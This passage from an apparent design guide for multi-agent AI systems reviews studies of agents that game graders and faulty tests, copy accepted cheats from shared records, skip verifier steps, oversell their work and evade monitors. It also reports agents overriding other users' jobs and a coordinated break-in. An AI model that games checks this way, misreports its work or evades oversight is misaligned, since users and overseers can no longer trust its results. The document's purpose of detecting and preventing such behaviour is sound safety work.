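The average time is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x is 1/2. Half the executors then wait half an hour for the machine, and the other half spend an hour testing their own changes. This split does not last by itself, because an executor doing its own tests can save almost half an hour by switching to the machine. A charge for using the machine, equivalent to half an hour, would keep the split stable by making both options equally good for each executor.

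In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, the conflict is sharper. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives

received = requested · (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one then requests 8, it receives about 5.6 and each of the others receives 2.8. If all five request 8, each receives 2, half of what it would have received if all had requested 4. The researchers tried three prompts, including one that made staying within the limit the agent's main goal, but none eliminated the losses from excessive requests.

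Anthropic's agents did something similar with a job queue when they had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, which may not be typical, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Agents running the same model make such congestion more likely because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name. (Agents can also copy a shortcut they see another agent take, but that is a separate problem.) Giving each agent a different input may help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose among services with limited capacity, and giving each agent a different random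 number reduced the waste. In two of the models, the same set of numbers led to markedly different results depending on whether agents in a group shared a number or had different ones.

Charging agents for some actions can also help. Huang and colleagues had three agents compete for 20 cheap hours on a processor when each needed 10. An agent that finished part of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this move was free, two agents tended to promote each other until they had used up the cheap hours, and the third could not afford to finish. When the move cost $80, two agents cooperated only briefly and shut out the third less often. The experiment had only six trials. For a job queue like Anthropic's, it is simpler for the harness to limit how often each agent may send a request.

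### Separate agents for separate users

The agents in a shared environment may each serve a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. In the paper's first environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent that ran computing jobs overnight, and the agents shared one token budget. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most.

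With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

Many agents took no action, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 percent. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. An agent whose user has only unimportant jobs may also be right not to act. But scores were lower where fewer agents took part, and adding a lead agent to set priorities improved the result at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value,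 teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator.

A designer who looks only at the group score can miss harm to individual users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than other runs of the same scenario.

The second environment was a queue of software repairs that could not all be tested before a release. Teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 percent for the coordinator. The teams rarely handled the most valuable repairs first. Both models reached 97 percent when teams had a lead that dropped the last repair from the queue and a priority order that every agent knew. Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order alone, so the improvement probably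 came from the order rather than the lead.

In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent that wanted to book an urgent patient had to move another patient's routine appointment, rebook that patient and notify them. Sonnet 5's agents often avoided this work by offering the urgent patient a place on a waiting list, giving self-care advice or referring them to the emergency department. They did so for 53 percent of the patients they failed to book in time when each caller gave all the facts at once, and for 78 percent when the facts arrived over several calls. Opus 5's agents more often booked the patient for a later day. Missing information does not explain most of Opus 5's failures. Even when the facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all of them by the end of the run in 80 percent of those failures.

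More communication did not solve this. With Opus 5, teams with direct messages succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases, compared with 81.0 percent for teams without them, although both could read shared patient notes. Clear instructions worked much better. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to replace a same-day appointment with anything else, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5. Both results are better than the coordinator's, but the comparison is uneven because the coordinator did not have these instructions.

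Instructions were less effective in the last environment, where assistants placed a group order or booked a trip together. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when they had read it and 19 to 36 percent of the time when they had not. Written rules against ordering early and overriding other agents helped the Claude teams, but those teams still did much worse than the coordinator.

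The researchers then repeated runs that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5 percent of the repeats with no changes, and in 47.4 percent when only a lead could place the order. It did so in 73.1 percent when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The same block raised Sonnet 5's rate from 30.3 to 62.3 percent. A lead is useful when nobody sets priorities, but it doesn't help if the lead also orders before reading its messages. These results also support enforcing required steps in code.

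### Does a tight budget make agents skip checks?

An agent short of tokens or time seems likely to skip checks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that an agent with too little time left must choose between failing the task and skipping a safety check. The experiments described above do not test this, because none compares runs that differ only in the stated budget. Huang and colleagues varied the price of a favour in a queue, not the tokens or time needed for a check.

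Two experiments with fixed budgets come closer. *SeVerus* (2026) tests whether agents can prove that Rust programs are correct. Two models, Sol and Luna, had a budget of $5. Sol often used all of it, while Luna, whose tokens cost about 18 times less, often stopped early for no good reason. On the 44 problems where Sol ran out of money in at least one attempt, Luna spent a median of only $0.73. An automatic checker flagged shortcuts, mostly unproved steps in place of proved ones, in 24 percent of Luna's attempts and 13 percent of Sol's. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not rule out budget pressure as a cause of shortcuts, but an agent can evidently take them without running short of money.

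*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable tools that need little compute. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs when the tokens ran out. The researchers repeated those 21 runs with the same stated budget but let the agents exceed it. Some results improved substantially. Other agents had produced poor work without reaching the limit. The comparison measures the effect of being cut off, but not whether knowing about the limit makes agents skip checks, because both versions stated the same budget.

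A designer can run the missing experiment on the billing repair by comparing stated budgets of 60,000 and 32,000 tokens. The full workflow, including the verifier, needs 30,000 tokens, so it fits within both budgets, whereas a budget of 25,000 would force the agents to leave something out. The model, task and prompts should otherwise stay the same, and the harness should not stop the run at either limit. The planner must be free to skip the verifier, so the experiment should run in a test system, not one that handles real bills. If the planner calls the verifier less often with the smaller budget, the stated limit is a likely cause.

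The agents may also misjudge how much of their token budget is left. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task whether they can finish within a token limit and how many more tokens they need. The designer could ask the planner the same questions to see whether it wrongly estimates that too few tokens remain to run the verifier. Asking them in a separate set of runs would keep them from affecting the main comparison. To test deadlines, the designer could use the 11-level scale in *PropensityBench* (2025), which ranges from no deadline to one that has already passed.

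If the planner calls the verifier in 95 percent of runs with the large budget and 85 percent with the small one, the experiment needs about 140 runs at each budget to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 30 cents per run, all 280 runs would cost about $84.

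## Stopping one agent's shortcut from spreading to others

An agent with a clear assignment and plenty of tokens may still take a shortcut after seeing one succeed. Agents see one another's work through a shared record, such as the notes file in the billing repair. Suppose Executor 2 saves refund code that is correct only for the three customers in the tests, and the planner accepts it. The next agent that opens the folder finds a shortcut that was accepted and may copy it.

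### The Google DeepMind swarm

This happened in the Google DeepMind experiment mentioned earlier, in which Paglieri and colleagues had 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. The system added every proof that passed the automatic grader to the library, then closed the problem to every agent except the one that had submitted first.

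In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. Clark recounts that the agents "solved" the other 34 within 27 minutes. The problems included conjectures that no mathematician had proved, so anyone watching would have had good reason to be suspicious.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters (9 percent) cheated outright, and converts (5 percent) hesitated before cheating. Whistleblowers (24 percent) refused and protested, for example by warning others or filing bug reports. The remaining 62 percent never noticed the flaw because the problems ran out so quickly.

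The 14 percent cheating figure understates how willing the agents were, since most of them never faced the choice. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 (37 percent) used it. The groups also overlap a little, because some converts reported the flaw and suggested repairs while using it. These counts come from one run, but The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs.

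### First-come credit and automatic publication

Only the first agent to close a problem got credit for it, which put honest agents at a disadvantage. Once cheating began, a problem closed every 48 seconds on average, so an agent that needed half an hour for a real proof could not get credit for any of them. Agents that switched to cheating said they gave up on honest proofs partly because they had repeatedly lost problems to agents that had done a fraction of the work. If several agents could earn credit for the same problem, an honest proof would still count after another agent had closed it, although cheating would still take less effort.

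Automatic publication to the library spread the method for getting false proofs accepted. Agents that searched the library for good proof techniques found the false proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and saved the method in their own notes. The library also undermined the prompt's warning that the system would detect any cheating and give it no credit. After seeing false proofs accepted, one agent concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

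The researchers did not run a comparison swarm without the library or without first-come credit, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. Controlled experiments are better evidence of the record's effect.

### One sentence about acceptance

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis fixed in advance, with 20,111 agents in total. Every agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that treated the test inputs as special cases and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent made the test pass.

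Agents in teams could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Correct code never passed these tests, so the harness always labelled it "rejected".

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid found that one sentence explained the difference: teams were told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such sentence.

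A designer could easily write a sentence like this just to be helpful. In the billing repair, it might be "the planner accepts any change that passes the tests". An executor that reads this could reasonably conclude that passing the tests matters more than getting refunds right.

In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the file held the teammates' actual submissions, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead the next one to cheat too.

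In another experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. It raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Permission or method

Agents may copy a shortcut because its acceptance shows them that nobody enforces the rule. They may also copy it because they can't get correct code past the faulty test and find code in the record that passes. Changing the labels should help in the first case, but in the second the designer has to hide the code itself.

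Several of Vaid's experiments varied what the file contained. The table combines their results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Contents of the shared file | "Accepted" label | Sentence about acceptance | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A teammate's cheat | No | No | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat | Yes | No | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A teammate's cheat | No | Yes | 74 of 84 (88%) |
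| A teammate's cheat | Yes | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Seeing a cheat raised the cheating rate by 58 percentage points, even when nothing mentioned acceptance. The label and the sentence together added another 32 points. This split is approximate because the rows come from different experiments, but it suggests that once there is code to copy, the method matters more than the signs of acceptance. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". They could run the visible tests themselves and see that the code passed.

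Who wrote the code matters less. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

Permission clearly plays a part too. Many single agents cheated when they had no code to copy and had read only the sentence about acceptance. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered the cheating rate from 96 to 68 percent. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because a model's stated reasons can leave out the real ones.

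In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier under a rule about environmental certification, where the uncertified suppliers were cheaper. Every model could see how to break the rule. When the prompt described a small fine and unlikely audits, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8 percent of the time. News that another company had been fined raised this to 92 percent. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models. Learning what happened to others can therefore change an agent's behaviour even when it already knows how to break the rule.

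### When a shortcut spreads and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains of coding agents. Each agent receives examples of code that passed the tests, writes its own, and hands its passing code to the next agent. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing code changes at each step by the factor

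R = k · θ / u

Each agent sees k examples. It cheats with probability θ when exactly one of them is a cheat, and solves a task honestly with probability u when none of them is. If a small share x of the examples are cheats, an agent has about a k · x chance of seeing one and a k · x · θ chance of copying it. Dividing by u gives the approximate share of cheats among passing submissions, which is R · x, where R = k · θ / u. The share grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

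Suppose that each agent sees five examples and, if one of them is a cheat, copies it 10 percent of the time. If agents solve 80 percent of tasks honestly, R, the factor by which the share of cheats multiplies at each step, is about 0.63, and a 2 percent share falls to 0.5 percent after three steps. If they solve only 30 percent honestly, R is about 1.67, and the share rises to roughly 9 percent over the same three steps. Shortcuts therefore spread most easily on hard tasks, where there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

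Vaid's experiments were close to a worst case because no honest solution could pass, so every accepted solution was a cheat. The DeepMind swarm was in a similar position when the first agent cheated, since its members had probably already solved most of the easier problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in that swarm, also spread cheats readily in Hu and colleagues' hard tasks. In some chains, cheating increased after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive.

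Vaid also tested whether one cheater could affect a large group. The test used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others submitted correct code. On one problem, when these 64 honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent cheated three rounds later.

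The planted cheat cannot explain most of the initial 11 percent, because that is about 21 agents per network and only six could see the cheater's code. Many probably cheated because they saw correct code fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the file was empty. Copying seems to explain much of the later increase, since 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so one bad example doesn't always spread.

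### Which models copy

The two sets of experiments disagree about which models copy most. In Vaid's work, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model tested was much more likely to cheat after seeing one. But Hu and colleagues found that after seeing ten examples from an agent trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85 percent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent.

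The studies used different model versions and different cheats. Vaid's agents only had to return a wrong value for one test, while Hu and colleagues' agents had to interfere with the testing software. A model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't get the cheat to work. When GPT-5.5 could read the error messages and try again, it cheated on 25 percent of the tasks it had failed at first. Difficulty does not explain the behaviour of Opus 5.5, which evidently understood what was wrong with the test.

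*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a smaller trial with two other Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In 200 runs, an agent had to repair a small shopping program with a failing test that it could pass only by cheating or changing the tests. Some versions of the program already contained a similar cheat, marked as approved. None of the 80 agents given those versions copied the cheat, but none removed it either. Even when a model resists copying, a designer has to find and delete old shortcuts, because a different model may work on the same code next.

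About 80 percent of Vaid's agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The experiments show how a shortcut can spread after it appears, but not how often one appears in ordinary use. A designer should therefore test the model that the system will use on the kind of work it will do.

### What should enter the record

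Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents cannot see. In the billing repair, before adding the refund code to the shared file, the harness could try it on customers who do not appear in the visible tests. Code written only for the three sample customers would usually fail.

If a check lets through 20 percent of cheats and 95 percent of honest solutions, the formula above implies that R falls to roughly 0.20 / 0.95 of its former value. In the example with hard tasks, R drops from 1.67 to about 0.35, so the shortcut dies out. The check doesn't have to catch every cheat, but it must not reject too many honest solutions, because those solutions dilute the cheats that get through.

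An AI reviewer can stop one agent's shortcut from spreading to others if the designer controls what the reviewer sees. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers accepted more of them when told the code had passed the ordinary tests. It is safer to ask for a verdict before revealing the test result. The reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Being strict about which past runs an agent keeps as examples may look worse in a short trial. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), strict selection did poorly at first, but after about 2,000 runs it overtook a version that used only error-free examples. With looser selection, the agent fell further behind over time.

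Rejected cheats may also spread if other agents can still see them. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The experiment had no matching group that saw no cheat, so some of these agents might have cheated anyway. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from view would stop the copying. It seems sensible to hide them from working agents but keep them in the trace for human reviewers.

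Hiding cheats does not fix a faulty test, and agents may still decide to cheat if all they see is correct code failing. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that the test was faulty lowered cheating from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent for Luna. A note that the record was provided only for information lowered GPT-4.1's rate slightly, to 80 percent. The designer should correct the test if possible, and otherwise say plainly what is wrong with it.

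Deleting a bad entry from the shared record may also come too late, because an agent may already have saved the shortcut in its own notes. The DeepMind agent that discovered the flaw saved it in its own memory for future runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an old error that affects an agent's behaviour and one that the agent also writes into new notes. After a shortcut has spread, the designer has to search the agents' notes as well as the shared record.

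Starting new agents instead of continuing the same conversation may help stop a shortcut from spreading. When Vaid's agents moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When new agents received only the earlier agents' notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. A designer should still check the notes before passing them on, since DeepMind's agents wrote the cheating method into theirs.

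### Warnings from other agents

Honest agents can slow the spread if others see their warnings in time. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. When an honest agent used the team chat to name the faulty test and the rule, only 18 cheated. In an experiment with larger teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating stood at 12 percent after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 percent when they stayed silent.

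Warnings worked much less well against a cheat labelled "accepted". After the same chat warning, 82 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had that label, compared with 20 percent when it had no label. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach the team before the system accepts the work. The experiment did not vary when the warning arrived, but the advice is reasonable because the harness can still withhold the label if the warning comes early.

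A warning in every agent's prompt from the start may not be enough to stop a shortcut from spreading. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief warning of this kind almost completely stopped agents from adopting ideas that another agent was trying to spread, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. But a shortcut is probably harder to resist because it helps the agent finish its own task. DeepMind and Vaid both told every agent not to cheat, and many cheated anyway. Neither prompt warned agents that others might cheat and get away with it, so such a warning is still worth testing.

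Whistleblowers in the DeepMind swarm could not stop the cheating because they had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read these until the run was over. One whistleblower stopped proving theorems in protest, and another filed a report and left, so the swarm lost some of its honest workers.

A person who checked the complaints once an hour could have missed the whole episode, so the harness has to respond to some reports automatically. One whistleblower had already built a small test file that demonstrated the flaw. The harness could run such a file and, if the demonstration works, stop accepting new proofs until a person investigates. Requiring a working demonstration would also make it harder for agents to block competitors with false reports.

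Reporting takes time that an agent could spend earning credit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding agents for reports that a person or program has verified. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) suggests that designers might require agents to report wrongdoing. In the billing repair, the designer could make reporting part of the verifier's job and let the verifier reverse an acceptance. Vaid's result with the audit line suggests that a reversal would reduce copying but not end it.

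### Should the channels stay open?

Paglieri and colleagues argue against responding to the DeepMind case by stopping agents from communicating. Agents learned about the cheat through the library and messages, but honest agents also used the library to find the false proofs and the message board to expose them. The researchers want designers to provide open channels that people and agents can inspect, ways to settle disputes, and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

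Agents that have no channels may also create their own, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. In another incident in 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately secretly coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* of knowing no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it.

The argument is stronger for messages than for automatic publication. Without the library, the first DeepMind agent could still have cheated, but others would have had fewer chances to learn how. A designer can keep the message board open and add each proof to the library only after it passes a stricter check. Agents could still describe the cheat to one another, as some in the swarm did, but people monitoring the board would see those messages too.

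## Detecting shortcuts in the record of a run

A correct result is weak evidence that agents carried out the required steps. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 100 everyday personal-assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant. They graded each run for correctness and for safety, which meant avoiding harmful or prohibited steps. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 (9.9 percent) failed a safety requirement. In one task, for example, a private calendar entry helped the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent was not supposed to reveal the entry in its reply.

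The true figure could be lower or higher than 9.9 percent. A language model graded most of the tasks, and people who checked a sample of its safety verdicts agreed with only 10 of 17 fails and 81 of 84 passes. Some safety requirements also measure completeness. For example, an answer that never mentioned a child's school pickup failed the requirement to keep the pickup covered. Nor is 9.9 percent a rate of shortcuts, because not every safety failure saves work. But a designer who checked only correctness would have accepted all 2,589 runs.

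The designer has to examine the trace to find shortcuts. It makes sense to start with checks that a program can do on every run, then use a language model for the rest.

### Recording what happened

Zhang's survey lists seven kinds of event that the trace of a team should contain: starting a subagent, delegating, sending a message, using a tool, returning a result, combining results and stopping. It comes with a machine-readable trace format and a small program that checks whether a trace follows it. In the billing repair, the entry for a test run should also identify which version of the code the verifier tested. Otherwise the planner could change the refund code after the verifier approves it, and the trace would still look complete.

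The harness should write these entries, because an agent's report of its own work is only a claim. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that had to update a report on a user's spending and replied only that it had done so. The saved report gave $1,147 for purchases from Amazon, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The saved report alone would not reveal the mistake, because the retrieved data appeared only in the trace.

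Harnesses differ in what they record. In *ShellBench*, one harness removed long tool outputs from its traces, so Koc and colleagues could not measure how much text agents had read with it. Another recorded no token counts for one of the models. A designer should check for such gaps before writing rules that depend on the missing information.

The trace should also show when the harness produced a message. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the traces of 58 failed runs by a team of agents under one orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, human labellers had earlier blamed a different agent for the failure. Without a record of the interruption, the orchestrator could also appear to have stopped early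 to save work.

### Turning the workflow into checks

Process mining is a field that studies how organisations work by analysing the event logs that their software keeps. Its method for comparing a log with the intended process is called conformance checking, and the same method works on traces. Suppose that the harness records this run of the billing repair:

| Event | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
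| 1 | Planner | Starts both executors and assigns the two halves |
| 2 | Executor 2 | Runs three tests and returns the refund change |
| 3 | Executor 1 | Returns the invoice change |
| 4 | Planner | Combines the changes |
| 5 | Planner | Starts the summariser |
| 6 | Summariser | Returns the note to the finance department |
| 7 | Planner | Stops and reports that all tests passed |

The designer can write the required step as rules about which events must occur, in what order, and which agent must carry them out. A program then checks the trace against each rule.

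| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier returns a verdict | Broken |
| The summariser starts only after the verdict | Broken |
| The verifier itself runs all the tests | Broken |
| The verifier starts only after both executors return | Satisfied |

The run satisfies the last rule because the verifier never started. A designer who wrote only that rule would miss the shortcut, so every rule about when a step happens needs a second rule requiring that step to happen.

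In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) apply conformance checking to a payment system with several agents. They list every handoff from one agent to the next and compare the list with the intended one:

recall = intended handoffs that occurred / all intended handoffs

precision = intended handoffs that occurred / all handoffs that occurred

score = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision)

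Low recall means agents left out handoffs, and low precision means they added extra ones. If the two executors count as one stage, work in the billing repair should pass from the planner to the executors, back to the planner, to the verifier, back to the planner, and to the summariser, which makes five handoffs. The trace above contains three of these and no others. Recall is therefore 60 percent, precision is 100 percent and the score is 75 percent.

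The score does not identify the missing step. If the planner writes both changes itself and then calls the verifier and the summariser, the trace again contains three of the five handoffs and scores 75 percent, even though the independent check took place. The designer therefore needs to see which handoffs are missing.

Average scores can also hide rare omissions. Huang, Chua and Wang tested 18 models in 90,000 runs, and ten of the models sometimes skipped the step where the user confirms the payment. Runs that skipped it contained 8 of the 10 intended handoffs and scored 88.9 percent. GPT-4.1 completed every payment task, and its average score on payments was 99.96 percent. Since each skipped confirmation lowers a run's score by 11.1 points, that average implies only four or five skipped confirmations in 1,250 payment runs. Someone watching the average would probably ignore a gap of 0.04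 points, so counting the runs that break a rule is better.

Some rules concern individual tool calls. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that after every search, the agent must cite something at some later point. (G stands for "always" and F for "eventually".) In tests with simple arithmetic tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 percent of runs but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Some of these violations may be harmless, because agents sometimes made calls at the same time when the procedure listed them one after another. A designer should require a particular order only where it matters. In the billing repair, it does not matter which executor finishes first.

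In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked agents where particular functions and classes were defined in public software projects. Their rule was that every name, file path and number in an answer must appear in something the agent's tools had returned. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers met the rule. A single unsupported number is enough to break the rule, but the model had probably answered largely from memory instead of looking in the files. Across the models, accuracy fell from 52 percent on the most popular projects to 24 percent on the least popular ones, where memory would help less. An agent can also satisfy the rule by declining to answer, because the answer then contains nothing to check.

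People who know the work have to write these rules, and a mistake in a rule produces mistakes in the results. Where no written workflow exists, past traces can provide a first draft. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact diagrams from traces, showing which step can follow which. The diagrams record what agents did, including their mistakes, so if agents have often skipped the verifier, the diagram will include the skip as a normal path.

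If a program can check a requirement, it is usually preferable to a language model. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared the two on claims in research papers, giving both the same recorded evidence. The program detected all 553 planted faults. A language model detected 61.8 percent, and a version with a calculator detected 57.7 percent. The faults came from only two papers and were well suited to detection by a program, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

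### Finding steps that ran but did nothing

A verifier that says "looks correct" without checking anything can still satisfy the rules about whether and when it ran. The rule that it must run all the tests itself catches this crude case. Token use can reveal less obvious ones. If a verifier that normally uses 6,000 tokens returns a verdict after 500, somebody should read the record of that run.

Token use should only be compared between runs with the same model and harness. In *ShellBench*, models used an average of 500,000 input tokens per run in the Claude Code harness and 192,000 in one called Pi. A verifier may therefore use fewer tokens after a change of harness even if it checks as carefully as before. For subagents that work in parallel, the designer can also check whether they reduced the number of critical steps.

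A verifier may find an error without any agent acting on it. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error. The sample leaves out successful runs, where agents may have caught errors in time, so it cannot show how often agents ignore evidence in general. The results do show that tests should check both whether the verifier notices an error and whether the planner then acts on it.

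The most direct test is to give the verifier work with a known error. The test also needs correct work, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every planted error. *VerifierBench* (2026) uses four groups of cases, and the next table shows how they apply to the billing repair.

| Group | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A repair that the company's developers have approved | Pass |
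| Valid variant | A correct repair that calculates the refund in another way | Pass |
| Ordinary error | A repair that gives wrong refunds in February | Fail |
| Attack | Code that is right only for the three customers in the tests | Fail |

Sanayei and colleagues measured how often their verifier, Sauron, missed faults and how often it rejected clean runs. Sauron uses language models to examine both the trace and the final state. They made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version of a run and a clean version from the same task. The faults included invented claims and reports that did not match the trace. Sauron caught 97 percent of the faults and rejected 2 percent of the clean versions. The difference is 95 percentage points, compared with zero for a verifier that rejects everything.

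A small test can show whether a verifier checks anything, but it can't measure the detection rate precisely. If the billing verifier catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones that agents make. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test of 46 planted faults. The agent that wrote the programs made no faulty ones, so the planted faults could not be compared with real ones. A designer can reduce the problem by adding to the test set every real error that reached a customer.

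The removal test used during training also works for a finished system. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a test that disables one agent at a time by making it return only a message that it is unavailable, and later restores it. In another version, the agent does its normal work but presents it differently. This comparison is useful because a change of wording alone can alter what the other agents do.

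Because most drafts in the billing repair are already correct, a more informative test is to plant a wrong refund in a test copy of the system and run the repair with and without the verifier. If the error gets through only when the verifier is absent, the verifier is catching it. If it gets through both times, either the verifier missed it or the planner ignored the verdict, and the trace should show which. If it never gets through, another step can catch this kind of error without the verifier.

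### Having a model read the transcript

Some shortcuts are hard to express as rules. A program can check that a test run took place, but it may not recognise a summary that exaggerates what the tests covered. A language model can compare the summary with the rest of the transcript. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, used this method on about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the survey of traces.) The sessions came from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work.

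The study looked for two kinds of behaviour. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a review or check without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

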